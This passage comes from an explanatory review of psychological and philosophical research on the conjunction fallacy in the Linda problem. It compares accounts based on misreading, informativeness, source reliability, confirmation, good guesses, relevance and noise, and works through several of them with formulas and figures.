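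Hertwig and Chase think people use different strategies for ranking and estimating. As Neace and colleagues describe Hertwig and Chase's account, people who rank compare the options in pairs, using one fact about Linda at a time. Her student politics favours "feminist bank teller" over "bank teller", and nothing in the sketch favours "bank teller", so they rank the conjunction higher. People who estimate consider each option separately, weigh all the evidence for it and turn the result into a number. They are then more likely to use some rule to combine the probabilities of the two parts.

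Whether estimating numbers prevents the error depends on how people combine them. Suppose someone gives "bank teller" a 10% chance and "feminist" a 70% chance. Multiplying them, which is correct if the two are independent, gives 7%. Multiplying by a probability can't increase a number, so people who multiply obey the conjunction rule. Averaging breaks the rule whenever the two chances differ, because the result is higher than the lower chance. If the lower chance counts for 80% of the average and the higher one for 20%, the result is 22%.

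*Exploring the Overestimation of Conjunctive Probabilities* found that a weighted average fitted most people's estimates better than multiplication did. When people had memory aids, multiplication fitted better and their estimates improved. This helps explain why errors are still common when people estimate probabilities. Many people may be averaging the probabilities of the parts, which almost guarantees an error, and multiplication is harder when they have to keep several numbers in mind.

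Averaging could also explain why, in Wedell and Moro's results, estimating reduced errors more when both events were likely than when one was likely and the other unlikely. With chances of 60% and 70%, the weighted average is 62%, only two points above the lower chance, so a slightly low estimate would satisfy the conjunction rule. With chances of 10% and 70%, the average is 22%, which is 12 points above the lower chance, so a slightly low estimate would still break the rule.

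Hertwig and colleagues argue that violations of the conjunction rule are feeble because response mode, fillers and wording influence them. Tentori and Crupi disagree. The variation shows that the 85% error rate is not a fixed measure of human ability. But someone who multiplies correctly on paper and wrongly in their head has still made a mistake, and someone who estimates well but ranks badly may have made one too.

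### Moro's argument from estimates

The exclusion reading predicts the same error whether people choose, rank or estimate numbers. Someone who ranks the conjunction higher because "bank teller" seems to exclude feminists should also give the conjunction the larger number. Moro argues that most people do not, so the exclusion reading can't be the main reason they rank it higher.

The argument is strong for estimates of frequency, since most of those studies found error rates of a third or less. It is weaker for estimates of probability, because more than half of participants gave the conjunction the larger number. The Scandinavia estimates add little to the argument, since the statement about people without blue eyes already discourages the exclusion reading.

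If people read the statements the same way whether they rank or estimate, the exclusion reading can cause no more errors in ranking than the total number in estimating. In Sloman and colleagues' study, that limit is 33 of the 70 points, so more than half of the ranking errors need another explanation. In Neace and colleagues' first experiment, the limit for questions about probability is 56 of 88 points, which leaves about a third of the errors to explain in some other way. That share is even smaller in their second experiment.

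A defender of the misunderstanding hypothesis can say that the response mode changes how people interpret the wording. This is quite plausible, since counting may lead people to include everyone a word covers, as a waiter would if asked how many customers had coffee, while choosing or ranking leads them to look for a contrast.

If estimating reduces errors by stopping people from reading "A" as "A and not B", it should make little difference when something else already prevents that reading. Wedell and Moro included "A and not B" in all their problems, and only about 10% of participants misread "A", but people still made more errors when choosing than when estimating. Correcting a misreading in 10% of people could lower the error rate by at most ten points. In the Scandinavia problem, which also included "A and not B", the error rate was at least 29 points lower when people estimated, though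 the comparison is between two different samples.

Wedell and Moro also had the same people do both tasks, and the order made no difference. If estimating had led people to the intended reading, some of them should have kept it when they later chose. The result also counts against the nested-sets hypothesis, because people who had just noticed an overlap should have remembered it. It fits Hertwig and Chase's account better, since people could switch strategies with each task. Wedell and Moro conclude that the way people respond strongly determines how they think about conjunctions.

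A defender of the hypothesis could still say that people interpret the words differently in each task. To test this, researchers could find participants who give "bank tellers" the larger number but rank "feminist bank tellers" higher, and show them their two answers side by side. Participants who had changed their interpretation should be able to explain that when ranking, they took "bank tellers" to mean those who aren't feminists, while participants who had made a mistake should want to change an answer.

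Some people might invent their explanation on the spot, so it would help to measure how they interpret "bank tellers" without asking them to defend an answer. One group could read the instructions for ranking and another the instructions for estimating. Each person would then shade the area for "bank tellers" on a diagram of two overlapping circles instead of answering. If being asked to rank rather than estimate changes how people interpret the phrase, more people in the ranking group should leave the overlap blank.

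## Could people be giving a good answer to a different question?

Someone can understand every word of the Linda problem as the experimenter intends and still mistake what the experimenter is asking for. They may think they should give the most useful statement about Linda, or the one that the sketch best supports, and give a good answer to that question. Researchers have described in some detail what people might be judging instead of probability. This excuses the answer only if people believe that the experimenter asked for that other judgement. If they know that the question is about probability and make the other judgement anyway, their answer is still a mistake, even if such an account explains why they made it.

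### Informative answers

The conjunction is less likely to be true than "Linda is a bank teller", but it gives more information about her. Jonathan Adler, who also proposed the exclusion reading, suggested in 1984 that people may weigh how informative an answer is against its chance of being true. Hertwig and Gigerenzer reach a similar conclusion because they think people hear "probable" as "plausible" or "believable". They predicted that people would break the conjunction rule about as often when asked how believable, rather than how probable, each statement is, and found that the two wordings gave equivalent results. This fits their view, but also the view that people understand both words and judge both by how well Linda matches the description.

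The philosopher Isaac Levi had proposed a formula for this kind of trade-off in 1967, as part of a theory of belief, and later suggested that it could explain the conjunction fallacy. Dorst and Mandelkern (2021), in *Good Guesses*, set it out as follows:

score = P(answer) − q × (share of the possibilities that the answer leaves open)

The number q, between 0 and 1, stands for how much a person wants an informative answer. The Linda problem has four possibilities, because Linda may or may not be a bank teller and may or may not be a feminist. Suppose she has a 10% chance of being a bank teller and, if she is a bank teller, an 80% chance of being a feminist.

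| Answer | Probability | Share left open | Score when q is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| She is a bank teller | 0.10 | 1/2 | −0.15 |
| She is a bank teller and a feminist | 0.08 | 1/4 | −0.045 |
| She is a bank teller and not a bank teller | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The conjunction scores higher than the single statement, as Levi wanted. When q is 1, an answer's score is its probability minus the probability it would have if all four possibilities were equally likely, so the score measures how far the evidence favours the answer over an even split. A longer statement can logically score higher, so anyone who thought the task was to rank answers this way would have answered correctly.

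The last row shows why Dorst and Mandelkern think Levi had the right idea but the wrong formula. A contradiction always scores zero, which is higher than the score of either sensible answer, but nobody thinks "she is and she isn't" is the best thing to say about Linda.

Tversky and Kahneman had already considered the general idea and thought it unlikely that people would take a request to rank statements by probability to mean ranking them by the value of the information. Moro has a similar doubt. "Which of these two things is more probable?" is a fairly clear question, and a defender has to explain why so many people would answer it with a compromise between truth and information. People also make fewer errors when they estimate numbers, a result Moro uses against the exclusion reading. That is hard to explain here too, because "feminist bank teller" is just as informative whether people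 rank it or put a figure on it. Bets are a further difficulty, because an informative answer earns no extra money.

### Reports from a source that may be unreliable

The philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann proposed in 2003 that people treat the options as things somebody has told them. *Unreliable Sources and the Conjunction Fallacy* (Jarvstad and Hahn, 2009) describes their model and reports its first test. In the model, one source says that Linda is a bank teller, and another says that she is a bank teller and a feminist. The listener doesn't know whether either source is reliable and has to judge how far to believe each one.

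A reliable source reports a statement if it is true and stays silent if it is false. An unreliable source pays no attention to the facts and makes any given report with probability g. Let r be the listener's initial trust in a source, and let s and t be the probabilities of A and B before anyone reports anything. If A and B are independent, Bayes' theorem gives

P(A, given a report of A) = s × [r + g(1 − r)] / [s × r + g(1 − r)]

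P(A and B, given reports of both) = s × t × [r + g²(1 − r)] / [s × t × r + g²(1 − r)]

The g is squared in the second formula because an unreliable source has to make two reports by chance.

Suppose that Linda has a 5% chance of being a bank teller and a 90% chance of being a feminist, that the listener thinks each source has a 50% chance of being reliable, and that an unreliable source makes any report half the time. The first formula gives 0.0375 / 0.275, or about 0.14. The second gives about 0.0281 / 0.1475, or about 0.19, so the listener should believe the longer report more than the shorter one.

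The reason is that the listener ends up trusting the second source more. "Linda is a bank teller" sounds wrong, so hearing it lowers the listener's trust in the first source from 50% to about 9%. The second source makes the same unlikely claim but adds one that sounds right, so the listener's trust in that source falls only to about 15%. With these figures, the addition helps only if its own probability is above about 0.61.

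The listener doesn't break the conjunction rule, because the two probabilities rest on different evidence. Someone who has heard only the second source should give "bank teller" a probability of 0.195 and the conjunction 0.191, which satisfies the rule.

If people see the task this way, their answer is not an error at all under the model. But it is hard to believe that they do, because nobody in the Linda problem asserts that she is a bank teller. Both statements also come from the same experimenter, and the participant has no reason to trust the experimenter more on one than on the other. Levi also criticised the model's account of the task.

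Jarvstad and Hahn wrote a problem to give a fair test to the idea that people judge a statement partly by how trustworthy its source seems. Sixty undergraduates in Cardiff read Tversky and Kahneman's description of Bill, who seems likely to be an accountant and unlikely to play jazz. The questionnaire said "You are told one of the following" and asked how much they would believe each statement, from 0 to 100. One group rated a likely statement, an unlikely one and their conjunction. For a second group, the conjunction also contained another likely statement, which should make the source seem more trustworthy and produce more errors. For a third, it contained another unlikely statement (that Bill surfs), which should produce fewer errors.

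The error rates were 60% in the first two groups and 45% in the third. The third group's rate is lower, as the model predicts, but with 20 people in each group the difference could easily be due to chance. The test of the second group was also weak, because people did not rate the extra "likely" statement reliably above 50.

Jarvstad and Hahn then used each person's ratings of the parts to predict their rating of the conjunction, and compared the model with two simpler ones. The first averages the parts. The second, which Wyer proposed in 1976, takes the midpoint between that average and the product of the parts. For chances of 10% and 70%, the average is 40%, the product is 7%, and Wyer's rule gives 23.5%.

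| Model | Total squared error (lower is better) | People whose error or lack of error it predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Source reliability | 3.25 | 30 of 60 |
| Wyer's rule | 1.82 | 34 of 60 |
| Averaging | 3.50 | 37 of 60 |

Tossing a coin would also get about 30 of the 60 right, and the differences in the last column are too small to rank the models with confidence. The reliability model failed more clearly on the average ratings. Based on the average ratings of the parts, it predicted that people would rate the conjunction below the unlikely statement, but on average they rated it higher. Jarvstad and Hahn conclude that distrust of the experimenter may cause some errors but probably not most of them.

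Neither Wyer's rule nor averaging excuses anything. Both describe people who know they should combine two chances and combine them badly.

### How much the evidence helps

In the philosophy of science, evidence confirms a hypothesis if it raises the hypothesis's probability. The simplest measure is the difference between the probability after the evidence and the probability before it:

confirmation of H by E = P(H given E) − P(H)

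Evidence can make a hypothesis much more probable and still leave it improbable, and it can add nothing to the probability of a hypothesis that is already almost certain. The following invented figures for Linda show how a conjunction can be better confirmed than one of its parts.

| | Before the sketch | After the sketch | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank teller | 2% | 1% | −1 point |
| Bank teller and feminist | 0.2% | 0.7% | +0.5 points |

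The conjunction is less probable than "bank teller" in both columns, but the sketch supports the conjunction and counts against "bank teller". A person who ranks the statements by how much the sketch supports each one will put the conjunction first.

In most well-known problems, the added statement is both probable and well confirmed, so either property could be causing the errors. Tentori, Crupi and Russo (2013), in *On the determinants of the conjunction fallacy*, separated the two. In one of their problems, participants learned that a person called O. has a degree in violin performance and chose the most probable of three hypotheses:

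- O. is an expert mountaineer.
- O. is an expert mountaineer and gives music lessons.
- O. is an expert mountaineer and owns an umbrella.

Most people judged that the degree supports giving music lessons more than it supports owning an umbrella, but that O. is more likely to own an umbrella, since almost everyone does. Of those who wrongly chose a conjunction, 83% chose the one with music lessons and 17% the one with the umbrella. Another problem had no background evidence, and the hypotheses were that M. is Swiss, that M. is Swiss and can ski, and that M. is Swiss and has a driving licence. Being Swiss supports skiing more, but people thought the licence more probable. In 79% of the errors, people chose the conjunction with skiing.

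These percentages are shares of the errors, not of all participants, so they show which conjunction people wrongly choose more often, but not how many people make the error. They still count against several rival explanations. *What can the conjunction fallacy tell us about human reasoning?* points out that averaging, random error and source reliability all imply more errors as the added statement becomes more probable, and so should favour the umbrella. The exclusion reading in its simple form also favours the umbrella, because if "expert mountaineer" meant a mountaineer who neither teaches music nor owns an umbrella, the umbrella option would be the most probable on the list.

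Tentori's chapter treats the answer as a real error and proposes confirmation as its cause. It also suggests that people may report confirmation when asked for probability because confirmation is easier to judge. In a 2016 study, Tentori and colleagues asked 200 students at University College London whether they could ski, liked cigars and so on. From the replies they worked out how probable each trait was for a male or a female student, and how much knowing the student's sex changed that probability, which is the measure of confirmation. Other students then judged both quantities for 56 cases, twice, about a week apart. Their judgements of confirmation were more accurate and more stable than their judgements of probability, and also predicted the direction of the errors in the latter.

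The chapter presents this as a more exact version of representativeness. In 2001, Tenenbaum and Griffiths proposed a precise definition of how representative some evidence is of a hypothesis, and that definition is also a standard measure of confirmation. The theory also covers cases without a sketch. A heart attack makes it more likely that Mr F. is over 55, so the other half of the conjunction supports the added statement.

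Someone who agrees with all this could still excuse the answer. If people sincerely think the experimenter wants to know what the sketch supports, they have judged support well but been marked on probability. The experiments on the violinist can't distinguish a mistaken judgement of probability from a correct judgement of support, because both lead to the same choice. Bets help somewhat to separate the two, because the people who bet on conjunctions had good reason to care about probability.

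Researchers also dispute whether confirmation causes the errors. The philosopher Jonah Schupbach tested an early version of the theory in three experiments. In the first, people tended to make the error even in problems that did not meet the theory's conditions. In the other two, they tended not to make it in problems that met all the conditions. Schupbach concluded that confirmation is at best a weak cause. Crupi and Tentori replied with new data and argued that his results, properly interpreted, do not refute their view.

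Fisk, Marshall and colleagues (2023) ran a later test based on differences between people, reported in *An evaluation of the role of inductive confirmation*. They gave 80 students and staff at an English university five problems, including Linda, Mr F. (renamed Tom) and the violinist. Participants estimated the probability of each part and of the conjunction, then marked on a scale how far one piece of information strengthened or weakened each hypothesis. Between 33% and 44% made the conjunction error, depending on the problem.

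In the three problems with a sketch, people who thought the sketch strongly supported the added statement were not significantly more likely to make the error. They gave the added statement a higher probability, but they did not give the conjunction a higher one. Errors were more common among people who thought the sketch counted against the single statement, as one part of the theory predicts. In the two problems without a sketch, the link between confirmation and error fell just short of significance in a simple analysis but was significant in one that allowed for differences between individuals.

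These results weaken the theory less than they seem to. Fisk and colleagues gave everyone a well-supported added statement and tested whether people's answers varied with small differences in how strongly they thought it was supported. Tentori, Crupi and Russo tested a much larger contrast, between a well-supported statement and an unsupported one. Support can matter a great deal across problems even if it matters very little among people who all think that a violinist is likely to teach music.

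Trpin and Hartmann (2024), in *Explaining the Conjunction Fallacy*, also regard the answer as a genuine error, but think that people judge how well each option explains the evidence. Their example is an egg that has hatched. They expect most people to say that "the egg was fertilised and a hen was brooding on it" is more probable than "a hen was brooding on the egg", because the first explains the chick better. By their calculation, confirmation theories predict the opposite. They have not run the experiment, and the calculation assumes that if a hen sat on the egg, fertilisation makes no difference to whether it hatched. But an unfertilised egg won't hatch however long a hen sits on it. A chick therefore confirms fertilisation very strongly and makes the two options equally probable, so the example distinguishes the theories less well than they hope.

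### Good guesses

Dorst and Mandelkern try to answer the complaint that nobody would bring informativeness into a question about probability. They argue that people do so whenever they guess. Suppose that Latif has offers from four law schools, and that among students with the same offers, 38% chose Yale, 30% Harvard, 20% Stanford and 12% New York University (NYU). A sensible person asked where Latif will go may say "Yale", although "not Yale" is more likely. "Yale or Harvard" is also a reasonable guess. "Yale, Stanford or NYU" is a strange guess, even though it is slightly more probable than "Yale or Harvard".

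To explain this pattern, they propose that a guess has the value

P(guess) × J^Q

where Q is the share of the possible complete answers that the guess rules out, and J, which is at least 1, is how much the guesser cares about being informative. When J is 1, only probability counts, and the best guess is the one that can't be wrong. As J grows, more specific guesses become better. With Latif's figures, "Yale or Harvard" is the best guess when J is between 2.80 and 10.25, and "Yale" is best above that.

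In the Linda problem, "bank teller" rules out two of the four possibilities and the conjunction rules out three. The conjunction is therefore the better guess if

P(A and B) × J^(3/4) > P(A) × J^(1/2),

and dividing both sides by P(A) and by J^(3/4) gives

P(B given A) > 1 / J^(1/4).

If there is an 80% chance that Linda is a feminist given that she is a bank teller, any J above 2.44 is enough for someone to choose the conjunction. Someone who cares about information just enough to guess "Yale" would choose it whenever that chance was above 56%. The exclusion reading has a similar threshold of 50%. In both cases, how likely Linda is to be a bank teller makes no difference.

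The conjunction only has to be a better guess than "bank teller". "A feminist and not a bank teller" would be a better guess than either, but the experimenter doesn't offer it.

Several findings fit this account. Tentori and Crupi asked in 2012 whether it was more probable that a man called Mark is a scientist, or that he is a scientist and will win a lottery with 100 tickets. Depending on the version, Mark held 0, 1, 20, 50, 80 or all 100 tickets, and errors became more common with every increase. Under this account, people can also rate a conjunction as more probable than both of its parts, if each part makes the other likely enough. In one of Tversky and Kahneman's problems, a college runner called Peter has already run a mile in 4:06. Asked about a future race, 48% of participants thought the most probable outcome was that he would run the second half-mile under 1:55 and finish the mile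 in under four minutes, ranking this above either achievement alone.

Dorst and Mandelkern also answer the point about estimates. When the question is how many of 100 women are bank tellers, every number is a complete answer, and "20" is no more informative than "10". Informativeness should therefore no longer affect people's answers, and errors should become rare. This explanation works well for frequencies. But a percentage is just as complete an answer to "How probable is it?", so by the same argument errors should be rare when people estimate probabilities. In the experiments by Neace and colleagues, between 56% and 71% of people made such errors.

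On this account, adding "owns an umbrella" doesn't make an answer more informative, because umbrellas have nothing to do with what anyone wants to know about O. The umbrella option rules out no more of the relevant possibilities than "mountaineer" does, and is less likely to be true. Yet Dorst and Mandelkern also cite an experiment by Yates and Carlson about two unconnected events, a governor of Michigan succeeding in raising income tax and the actress Bo Derek winning an Academy Award, in which 56% of people still made the error. If listing these events together is enough to make both relevant, it's hard to see why listing the umbrella isn't. The experiment is just as difficult for the confirmation account to explain, since neither event supports the other.

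Other researchers have proposed different versions of the idea. Skipper, in *Good Guesses as Accuracy-Specificity Tradeoffs*, argues that Dorst and Mandelkern's formula breaks some plausible rules about good guesses, and replaces it with another way of balancing accuracy and specificity. Quillien, Bramley and Lucas (2025), in *Lossy encoding of distributions in judgment under uncertainty*, think that a guess is a compressed summary of everything a person considers possible, rather than a claim about one outcome. Their models accurately predicted how people made and interpreted guesses in four experiments. The models also explain why people dislike the guess "Some country will win the World Cup", even though it is certain to be right.

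How much guessing excuses the answer depends on how the question is worded. "What's most likely?" is an ordinary way of asking for a guess. Dorst and Mandelkern leave open whether "likely" can mean "good as a guess", in which case choosing the conjunction would not be a mistake, or whether people naturally take a question about probability as a request for a guess. But they accept that people who bet on a conjunction have reasoned badly. They attribute this to lack of practice, since people rarely have to separate the probability of an answer from its quality as a guess.

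### Relevance or confirmation?

In the violinist problem, giving music lessons is better confirmed than owning an umbrella, but it's also much more relevant to the topic. A reader who has just learned that O. has a degree in violin performance is likely to wonder about O.'s career, and owning an umbrella has nothing to do with that. Chung and colleagues point out that Tentori, Crupi and Russo's problems generally combine confirmation with relevance. The well-confirmed statement fits the topic and the merely probable one does not, so either confirmation or relevance could explain why people prefer the first.

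Chung and colleagues based their two experiments on the design of these problems and found that making the added statement relevant was enough to increase errors. An umbrella, for example, would be relevant in a conversation about who came prepared for rain.

If only confirmation mattered, relevance should have had no effect. It did have one, so the 83% and 79% can't be measures of confirmation alone. Confirmation may still play a part, since the experiments held it constant and so couldn't rule that out. A statement that is both relevant and well confirmed may tempt people more than one that is only relevant.

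It also offers a way to defend the exclusion reading against the violinist problem. If an option leaves out music lessons when another mentions them, the omission may suggest that O. doesn't give any, whereas leaving out umbrellas suggests nothing because nobody expects to hear about them. A person who takes both of the other options to mean that O. doesn't give music lessons should choose the option with the lessons if more than half of mountaineers with violin degrees teach. The same experiments therefore support two different defences of the participants, one in which they misread "mountaineer" and one in which they understand it but find it a poor answer. To tell these apart, researchers would need to ask the people who chose the relevant conjunction whether the first option includes expert mountaineers who give music lessons.

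### Errors from noise

Costello and Watts (2012), in *Surprisingly Rational*, need neither a misreading nor a different question. They propose that people estimate a probability by searching their memory and counting the occasions on which the event happened, and that they sometimes misread what is stored there. If the chance of misreading any one memory is d, the average estimate is

P + d − 2dP,

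which is too high for unlikely events and too low for likely ones. Individual estimates scatter around that average. When A and "A and B" have nearly the same probability, the scatter will often put them in the wrong order.

Suppose that a person searches 100 memories and misreads one in ten, and that the true probabilities are 5% for A and 4% for the conjunction. The person's estimates will average 14% for A and 13.2% for the conjunction. If the errors in the two searches are independent, the person will judge the conjunction more likely than A a little under 40% of the time. This person follows probability theory and still often makes the conjunction error. The answer is still wrong under this model, but misreading some memories is a much less serious fault than not understanding probability.

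In the model's basic form, noise can't push the error rate above 50%, because the conjunction's average is never higher than A's. Costello and Watts reply that rates of 80% or more come from misreadings and other defects in the original problems, and that careful experiments find rates between 10% and 50%. So although the model explains the error without misreading, misreading or something else is still needed to account for the 85%. The 10% to 50% range also favors the model too much, since Morier and Borgida found an error rate of 77% even with "A and not B" on the list. Costello and Watts note that the 50% ceiling disappears if recall is noisier for some kinds of event than for others.

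Their main evidence comes from combining estimates so that the noise should cancel. For any two events,

P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) = 0.

In their experiments, people's estimates of the four probabilities were individually biased, but the combination averaged close to zero. They argue that people who relied on rules of thumb would have no reason to get this right. But a certain kind of averaging would also produce this result. If people combine chances of 10% and 70% by giving the lower one 80% of the weight for "and", and the higher one 80% of the weight for "or", their estimates will be 22% and 58%, which add up to 80%, as the two original chances do.

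If people averaged the probabilities of a conjunction's parts, they would almost always commit the fallacy, but many conjunctions produce few errors. Håkan Nilsson, Peter Juslin and colleagues therefore add noise to a weighted average. In their model, noise sometimes prevents the error, so people whose judgments are less consistent should make fewer errors, whereas Costello and Watts predict that they should make more.

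Both models gain some support from problems with no single person to picture. Gavanski and Roskos-Ewoldsen found in 1991 that errors are frequent when people judge imaginary aliens, and also when the two halves of the conjunction are about different people, as in "Bob is a bank teller and Linda is a feminist". Resemblance explains little here, while a faulty or noisy way of combining two probabilities explains more. But noise can't explain why people think the violinist is more likely to be a mountaineer who teaches than a mountaineer who owns an umbrella. Nearly every mountaineer owns an umbrella, so the umbrella option is closer in probability to "mountaineer" alone, and random error should have made people rank it first more often than the teaching option.
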